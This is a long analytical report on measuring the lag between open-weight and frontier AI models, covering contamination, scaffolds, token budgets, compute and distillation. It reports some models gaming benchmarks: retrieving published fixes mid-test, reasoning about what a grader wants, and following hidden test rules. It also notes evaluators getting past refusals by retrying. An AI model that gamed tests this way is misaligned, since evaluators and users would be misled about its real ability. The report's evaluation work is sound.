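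Agents can also look up answers during a test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. In 63% of them, the model had retrieved the published fix from the web or the project's history. Scores dropped sharply when Jain's team at the coding company Cursor blocked these routes. Such lookups may inflate the frontier model's score more than the scores of follow-on models, which would make follow-on models look further behind than they are.

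Rewriting a test can show how much of a score depends on familiarity with the original. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names in ProntoQA, a public test of logical deduction (for example, "animal" became "angel"). The closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B did no worse on the new version. Only Falcon3 10B, also open-weight, scored significantly lower.

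Newer coding agents show larger drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a rerun of MaxxBench, which consists of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE with requirements or starting code changed by Lo and Lo. On the altered tasks, success rates fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These drops suggest that the models relied partly on familiarity with the originals, but the altered tasks may also be harder. The rerun included no closed models, so it can't show whether the gap to the frontier would widen. If closed models fell by a similar amount, the gap would hardly change.

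The evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro goes beyond a drop in scores. On 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, it stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. When the researchers prompted it to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though the task specifies none. It might have guessed these from choral convention, but guessing is a hard way to explain an earlier experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker, in which Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after they had edited the task to contradict it. Raschka's shortest lag, 64 days, is for this same model, and it is too low to the extent that his index includes tests the model had seen.

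### Tuned models and selected comparisons

Training towards a test is harder to prove than contamination, because the test questions don't need to leak into the training data. The usual evidence is uneven performance. LatchBio, a biology software company, reported in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3 had coding scores similar to those of GPT-5.6 and Mythos, but performed more like Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of LatchBio's biology benchmarks. That could just mean that Kimi K3 is better at coding than at biology. But LatchBio also read many of Kimi K3's 2,544 attempts and found the model repeatedly reasoning about what a "grader" would want, even when there was no grader. LatchBio had not noticed this in any other model. This suggests that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 heavily on automatically graded tasks, though not necessarily on the published benchmarks.

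Developers also choose which rival models to compare against. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April, it compared the model with others such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had come out earlier that month. *Model Drop*, a newsletter review, found that V4 Pro trailed the newer models on every shared benchmark, by as much as 15 points.

Closed developers' scorecards are no more reliable. Marie (September 2026) noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that published results alone would make Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. He rejected that ranking because companies publish such scores with very little information about the scaffold, prompts and tools used to produce them.

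Hiding the tasks does not solve this problem, since a developer can still run a private test many times and disclose only the best result. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaked tasks, any requirements that are tested but not stated in the tasks, and a second score on a cleaner subset. The second score would be especially useful for measuring the gap. If a follow-on model fell further behind on the clean tasks, and those tasks were no harder than the rest, contamination would be a much more likely explanation than difficulty.

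## How do test conditions change the measured gap?

A model's score depends on how the evaluator runs the test, even when the model has never seen the tasks. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. This 9.5-point difference is twice the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Most changes in test conditions also change the gap between models, because they help some models more than others.

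### Scaffolds

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in the same four scaffolds on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Each task had an eight-hour limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by two closed and two open-weight models.

| Scaffold | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3's gap to the better closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
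| OpenHands | 49 | 57 | 41 | 11 | 16 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 52 | 35 | 43 | 17 | 10 points |
| PI | 60 | 30 | 32 | 11 | 29 points |
| openJiuwen | 54 | 41 | 41 | 29 | 13 points |

The gap between GLM-5.3 and the better closed model ranges from 10 to 29 points. The ranking of the closed models also changes. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30 in PI.

Li and colleagues traced some of these differences to how each scaffold handles errors. Kimi K3 often sent file-editing commands without the text to be written. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, and it ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs for this reason across three benchmarks. In one of those runs, Kimi K3 had finished its design but written no code, while the same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a final command that never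 returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands, which helps explain why it did so well in PI.

Some of the spread in the table must be chance, since Li and colleagues scored only one run per task. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this effect by repeating runs with nothing changed. They ran seven models in three scaffolds on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Rerunning the same setup changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did switching scaffolds. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out differences of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

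They also found exceptions. On the larger set, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the scaffold OpenCode than in the other two, probably because OpenCode does not continue a response that reaches the length limit. On the hard set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold.

The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. Across Li and colleagues' four scaffolds, the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra varied by 38 points on Terminal-Bench 4, but by 11 and 8 points on their other two benchmarks, where most tasks had time limits of two hours or less. A hung command or an early stop probably lowers scores more on long tasks. If so, the choice of scaffold will affect the measured gap more as evaluators move to longer tests.

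*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used public leaderboards to estimate an agent's ability as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect specific to the pair. In 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 38%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the two effects were hard to separate. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the model's share was 81% and the scaffold's 14%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the overlap was much better, the shares were 88% and 8%, with 4% for the pair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar ratio for three open-weight models in three scaffolds. The model explained 2.7% of the variance in outcomes and the scaffold 0.3%, while most of the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance.

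These shares support measurements of large gaps more than small ones. The model's share is high partly because leaderboards include both weak and strong models. By Bulut's Terminal-Bench estimates, the odds of solving a task would typically differ by a factor of about two between equally good models in different scaffolds, and by about one and a half in the same scaffold. Both factors are far smaller than the factor of 14 that CAISI found between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but either could reverse the order of two closely matched models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports such a reversal on 45 software tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat a MiniMax model in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but lost to it in OpenCode.

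These reversals are hard to interpret when the tests are small. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one scaffold tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But each result came from only 15 tasks, and one of Sonnet's scores rose from 11 tasks to 13 when the same test was repeated.

### Prompts and reasoning settings

A prompt can change a score even when it gives no help with the problem. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt recommended by Z.ai. The prompt asked for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence score. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower. The prompt may have improved the model's reasoning, or it may just have made the final answers easier to grade.

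A drop of that size matters a great deal when scores are near 100%. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME with the prompt, 1.4 points behind GPT-5.5's perfect score. A five-point drop would more than quadruple the gap and cut GLM-5.2's odds of a correct answer from about 70 to 1 to about 15 to 1. An evaluator who used a generic prompt could mistake the added gap for a difference in mathematical ability.

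Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at the maximum setting. Li and colleagues requested "high" effort in every scaffold but warn that the same label may not give a model the same thinking budget in each one. The effect of the setting can also depend on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 and 3 points in the other two scaffolds. With 45 tasks, each rise amounts to only one or two tasks and could easily be chance.

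### Token budgets

An evaluator's choice of token limit used to matter little. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that most models stopped improving far below their limits. Newer agents keep making progress for much longer. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in compute produced about the same amount of further progress, with no plateau.

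Token budget has a large effect on measured time horizons. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on 3.1-hour hacking tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens, and on 10.5-hour tasks with 10 million. Lyptus also found that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the increase from the larger budget equals about ten months of progress, while the same study found that the open-weight model GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by only 5.7 months, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452*.

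The 10.5-hour figure is probably somewhat too high. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The model kept its earlier successes and got a second attempt at the failed tasks as well as a larger budget. It might have solved some of them on a second attempt even with 2 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an even larger effect on its own hacking tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier's time horizon at 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check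 its results, for example by running code. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress because it keeps results comparable over time and because, without it, the best models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt.

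Newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones do, so testing with a small budget can understate the frontier's lead. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A larger budget does not necessarily lengthen the lag in months, however. Suppose time horizons double every 4 months with the small budget and every 2.5 months with the large one. A follow-on model that matches the frontier of four months ago is four months behind with either budget, but its time horizon is half the current frontier's with the small budget and about a third with the large one.

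AISI's own comparison fits this pattern. When AISI raised the budget on its short hacking tasks to 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same older closed models. The lag would change if a follow-on model used the extra tokens less effectively than the older model it was paired with. On AISI's cyber range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, so a smaller budget would have made them look equal.

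Evaluators also count tokens differently. An agent rereads its growing history at every step, so most of the tokens it processes are repeats. CAISI gives full weight to the tokens a model writes, 23% to new input and 2% to total input. An agent could reread 100 million tokens of old material, and CAISI would count them as only 2 million weighted tokens. CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench is therefore less strict than a direct comparison with AISI's budgets suggests.

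### Hosting and numerical precision

An evaluator has to choose where and how to run an open-weight model, including at what numerical precision. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed but rounds the numbers more coarsely. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users.

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and on a mathematics test, AIME 2026, to check for errors. As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, matching these scores rules out gross errors but is weak evidence about long agentic tasks, where small losses in accuracy can add up. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake causes failure, an agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time succeeds in 61% of runs, compared with 37% for an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. Real agents recover from many mistakes, so the true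 effect would be smaller, but it could still be undetectable on a short question-and-answer test. CAISI did not publish a comparison of the 8-bit and 16-bit versions on agent tasks.

Using the developer's own service avoids some of these problems but gives the evaluator less control. Li and colleagues sent every request to the model's original developer and disabled automatic switching to other hosts. Even so, DeepSeek's service passed the images in four tasks to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so that score does not reflect V4 Pro alone.

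### Safeguards

A test of dangerous abilities can measure a model's willingness to help instead of its skill. SaferAI, a nonprofit, could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. If an evaluator scored refusals as failures, GLM-5.2 could appear to be better at hacking than Opus 4.7.

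CAISI avoided much of this problem by testing Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, which are safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block certain requests. Under these conditions, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the security puzzles in CTF-Archive and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%. If filters had blocked half of the puzzles that GPT-5.5 solved, its score would have fallen to about 35%, below that of GLM-5.2.

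CAISI tested the models, including GLM-5.2, without removing the refusals their developers had trained into them. These refusals could make an open-weight model look weaker than it would be for an attacker who removed them, but they seem to have made little difference. GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's ten trials of agentic exploit development, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by retrying a few times.

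Whether to test with safeguards on depends on how the measurement will be used. Testing with safeguards off comes closer to measuring what the developers have built and what their approved partners can use. A security team that relies on the public version of a closed model needs results with safeguards on, and it may find an older open-weight model more useful for some hacking tasks.

### Equal settings and equal effort

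Even when every model gets the same prompt, scaffold and budget, those settings may suit some models better than others. Evaluators often design and debug a scaffold around the models they know best. A model from another developer may then fail because it formats its commands differently, as Kimi K3 did in OpenHands. Training can make this worse. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another.

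Elicitation takes skilled work, and evaluators rarely report how much of it each model received. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes hacking competitions in which one participant spent 17 hours designing an agent and another team spent about 500. AISI says that its set-up probably understates the capabilities of open-weight models slightly, but the size of the shortfall is a judgement, because measuring it would have required the extra tuning that AISI skipped.

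An evaluator could instead pick the best scaffold for each model. In Li and colleagues' table, GPT-6 Astra's best score is 60% and GLM-5.3's is 43%, a gap of 17 points, which is near the middle of the range for shared scaffolds. Kimi K3's best score is 29%, which puts it 32 points behind GPT-6 Astra, compared with 49 points when both use PI. But the highest of four noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so the evaluator should choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and report results on another.

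*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends comparing models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. A buyer who has already chosen a scaffold can test each candidate in just that one.

### Equal cost instead of equal tokens

Runs with equal token budgets can also differ greatly in cost. On AISI's cyber range, one Claude Opus 4.5 run cost $85, enough for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.19 each. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 would be 1 − 0.95^71, or 97%. A GLM-5.2 run cost an estimated $46, so $85 would not quite cover two, and even two runs would raise a 5% chance to only about 10%.

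The figure of 97% requires a 5% chance on the particular task being attempted. A benchmark average of 5% does not establish that, because it can arise in very different ways:

| How the average of 5% arises | Tasks solved in one run | Tasks solved at least once in 71 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance | 5% | 97% |
| One task in ten has a 50% chance and the rest have none | 5% | 10% |
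| One task in 20 always succeeds and the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

Results from real agents suggest that the first row is much too optimistic. In Liu and Han's repeated runs on the 45 hard tasks, models solved between about 22% and 82% of them. If a model had the same chance of solving every task, two runs would disagree on roughly 30% to 50% of tasks, but the median observed disagreement was 13%. Models mostly solve and fail the same tasks each time, because a model that misunderstands a problem once is likely to misunderstand it again.

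Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise a success. A program that passes a reliable test is easy to pick out from 71 attempts, but a correct legal analysis may not be. In a real attack, a failed attempt can alert the defenders and make the next one harder. AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so their results don't reflect this risk.

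How a token budget is divided between runs also matters. AISI found that no model could complete its 32-step cyber range with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but on that evidence none of them would finish. Some tests also allow many answers within a single run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model could submit up to 999, so its score is not comparable with one from a test that accepts only the first answer.

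The exchange rate of 71 to one also depends on the scaffold. In Li and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's scaffold, and it solved more tasks in PI. An evaluator who matched spending to Astra's cost in DeepSeek's scaffold would give the other model about four times as many attempts as it should get.

More attempts don't help a model whose chance of success is zero, but a few failed runs cannot show that the chance is zero. A model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro is cheap enough for an evaluator to run many more times than that. If 71 runs on the cyber range, costing about $85 in total, all failed, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the model's chance of success per run was below about 4%.

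## How much of the gap comes from scale?

Part of the gap remains even when evaluators give every model the same test conditions. The most obvious cause is scale, which covers a model's parameters, its training data and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb that links them:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data.

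Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report on the first model in the series, describes an initial corpus of 27 trillion tokens. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on that much text would take about 6.5 × 10^24 operations.

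Frontier developers have far more compute than follow-on developers. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. These budgets don't measure the compute used to train any one model, because most of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments.

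### Similar scores from less compute

Epoch AI's data include compute estimates for several models with similar ECI scores. The ranges below use Epoch's published error margins, which it describes as 90% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Range | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 16 to 16,000 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 2 to 2,000 | 150.0 |
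| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 0.4 to 42 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 0.6 to 58 | 148.2 |

On the central estimates, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored a point below Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of its compute.

The ranges are wide because OpenAI and xAI publish few details, and Epoch AI labels its estimates for both companies' models "speculative". If the errors are independent, GPT-5 could have used between 0.2 and 700 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and there is roughly a one-in-six chance that Kimi K2.5 used more. The labels may slightly overstate the uncertainty, since each one describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and data size.

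An older pair of models gives firmer evidence, because Epoch AI is more confident in both compute estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 142.0 and used an estimated 33 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's updated R1, released three months later, scores 142.2 and used an estimated 4 × 10^24, about an eighth as many. The chance that R1 used more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about one in ten.

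Compute alone does not determine a model's score. On the central estimates, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower, and Ho thinks it was probably inefficient for its size. A follow-on model's compute saving therefore looks much larger when measured against Grok 4 than against GPT-5. The figures also leave out failed experiments, the compute behind any other model whose outputs the developer used, and often post-training, which Epoch AI records separately. A follow-on developer may therefore have saved less compute in total than its final training run suggests.

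### How fast the compute requirement falls

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the rate is constant, a developer with a tenth of the original compute would have to wait between seven months and two years to reach the same level.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Time to a tenfold saving |
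|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), pre-training only | 3× | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× (range 1 to 50) | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10× (2 to 50) | 12 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | 16× | 10 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 57× | 7 months |

Ho and colleagues (2025) describe capability as

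C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The result depends heavily on k. With the value from Llama 3.1 alone, the annual fall is about twentyfold.

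The same equation can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap comes from scale. With k at 0.168, ten times more compute adds 0.39 units of capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on this scale and 24 points apart on the ECI, so 0.39 units is about 9 ECI points (6 to 11 across the three Llama families). Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models. A tenfold shortage of compute could therefore explain the whole gap, even if follow-on developers' methods were just as good. But their methods may be worse, with distillation making up the difference. The Llama models also predate reasoning models, and nobody outside the laboratories knows the true compute ratio.

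The two highest estimates in the table come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published in December 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. The estimated yearly fall in compute ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so the median is a better guide than the average.

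A critic in the comments objected that wasteful models such as Grok 3 were driving the result. When the author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other objections remain, including that newer models may be better tuned to the tests and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute each time someone runs them. The author's and critic's forecasts for the following year ended up fairly close, at a twentyfold and a roughly thirteenfold fall.

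These methods need many models because a single pair can give absurd results. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to R1, compute fell eightfold in three months, which is a rate of about 4,000-fold a year. Most of that drop must reflect a difference between the two developers, or errors in the compute estimates, rather than three months of general progress.

### Why an old level is cheaper to reach

A frontier developer has to find out which methods work, and many of its experiments fail. A follower already knows that the target is reachable, and often knows roughly how to reach it. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the outline of its design, yet built a rival within seven months, with perhaps half the training compute. The rival scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for the original.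 Several laboratories likewise released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

Ho doubts that copying alone can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, for two reasons. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and frontier models would improve in the meantime. Frontier developers can also copy, most easily from open-weight models with published designs.

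How much a follower can borrow also depends on what produced the savings. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues, mainly from experience, that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data. A follower can buy data or generate it with another model. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. In small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 6 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. A developer with less compute would therefore gain less from such a method, even if it copied it perfectly. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, about a six-millionth of the estimated compute behind Kimi K2.5, so the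 pattern may not hold for current models.

### GLM-5.3 and post-training

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, built on the same base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated work environments and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Z.ai made the tasks more like "real units of expert work" (launch post, quoted by Constellation Research).

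| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Highest score listed for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 23.8 | 28.5 | 28.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo) | 1508 | 1769 | 1769 |

GLM-5.2 was 30 points below the highest listed score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, and GLM-5.3 was about 6 below. Z.ai ran that test itself, but Artificial Analysis ran GDPval-AA, where GLM-5.3 scored 261 points higher than GLM-5.2. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer GLM-5.3's work to GLM-5.2's about 82% of the time.

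GLM-5.3 improved unevenly on GLM-5.2. Its odds of solving a task were about eight times as high on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but only 1.3 times as high on Agents' Last Exam. GLM-5.3 also did much worse when Artificial Analysis gave more weight to private tests in October, so the headline scores probably overstate how widely the gains apply.

GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can improve a model a great deal in two months without making it larger or training a new base, but Z.ai did use more compute. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, quotes Z.ai as saying that it used more environments, more diverse tasks and "more compute spent training on them". The usual estimates of training compute can miss this added compute entirely, so two models with the same base can have the same compute figure and very different abilities.

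### What distillation transfers

Distillation lets a follow-on model learn from a frontier model's answers instead of discovering good answers by itself. In the original method, the smaller model learns from the larger model's full set of probabilities for each next token. An outside developer usually sees only the text, but can still collect worked solutions, code and records of agents completing tasks.

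Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute. Distillation also takes little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, which is less than a six-thousandth of GLM-5's initial corpus.

Distillation preserves some abilities better than others. R1 scores 97% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 72% on the graduate science test GPQA. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters still scores 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA. OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. A developer that distils for a few well-known tests can therefore match the frontier on those tests and remain well behind elsewhere. Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad abilities severalfold,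 but probably not tenfold.

Distillation also leaves out whatever the original model refuses to show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this argument to Kimi K3, which does much worse at hacking than its general scores suggest. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The pattern fits distillation, but Kimi K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot AI had trained it very little on hacking. Such training matters, since Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3's hacking scores rose sharply with post-training.

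The more specific accusations are harder to assess. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Ho estimates at 100 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training considerably. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. But Fable 5 became public only five weeks before Kimi K3 launched. Unless Moonshot AI had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers only late in training, so they cannot explain most of what Kimi K3 can do.

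Some analysts use the words and phrases a model overuses to infer which other models' outputs it was trained on. This method suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but Ho is unsure how reliable the method is. A model can also acquire another model's phrasing from text on the public web.

Lambert attributes GLM-5.3's success mainly to Z.ai's skill, its narrower focus on coding, and its habit of releasing models within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. Releasing faster shortens only the public lag. He does not think distillation is the main reason, because answers from another model don't supply the training environments or the systems needed to run them at scale. American data companies' growing sales of training environments to Chinese developers may also help. But Lambert also describes simple methods that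 Chinese laboratories could use at scale to extract frontier models' hidden reasoning, so distillation could have contributed to GLM-5.3 even if most of its gains came from reinforcement learning.

### Will limited compute widen the gap?

Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and weaker domestic chip production hold Chinese developers back. Frontier developers can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. Spending since then fits his argument. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew about fourfold a year to reach nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

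In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert is surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have for training and research. He says open-weight developers have plenty of talent and enough compute for well-established benchmarks. He still expects American closed models to pull clearly ahead, partly because their developers can learn from huge numbers of people using agents for real work. He also thinks Chinese open-weight laboratories might run short of funding as early as late 2026, which would affect their models three to nine months later.

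A steady gap up to mid-2026 is weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering. In the equation from Ho and colleagues, doubling the frontier's compute advantage adds less than 3 ECI points to the gap, or about two and a half months at the frontier's average pace. If the advantage took two years to double, the gap would grow by little more than one point a year. Epoch AI's estimates are too noisy to show such a small change. Better distillation or faster releases could also have hidden the effect.

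US chip rules now provide a more direct test. Ho listed renting advanced chips in overseas data centres among Chinese companies' ways around the shortage. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these overseas chips.

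Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model arrived as close to the frontier as before. A developer's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Moving from six-month to yearly releases would add about three months to Moonshot AI's average lag and six months to its longest lag. The lag for open-weight models as a whole would grow less if developers with other sources of compute released strong models in between. Any effect will take time to appear, because models that Chinese developers trained before 19 November can still come out on schedule.

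## How far behind are follow-on models in cybersecurity?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, but some results differ greatly. In July, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading closed models. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a well-known benchmark. Much of the disagreement arises because hacking involves several kinds of work and the tests cover different ones.

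### What the tests cover and leave out

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. An attacker needs both, but finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out.

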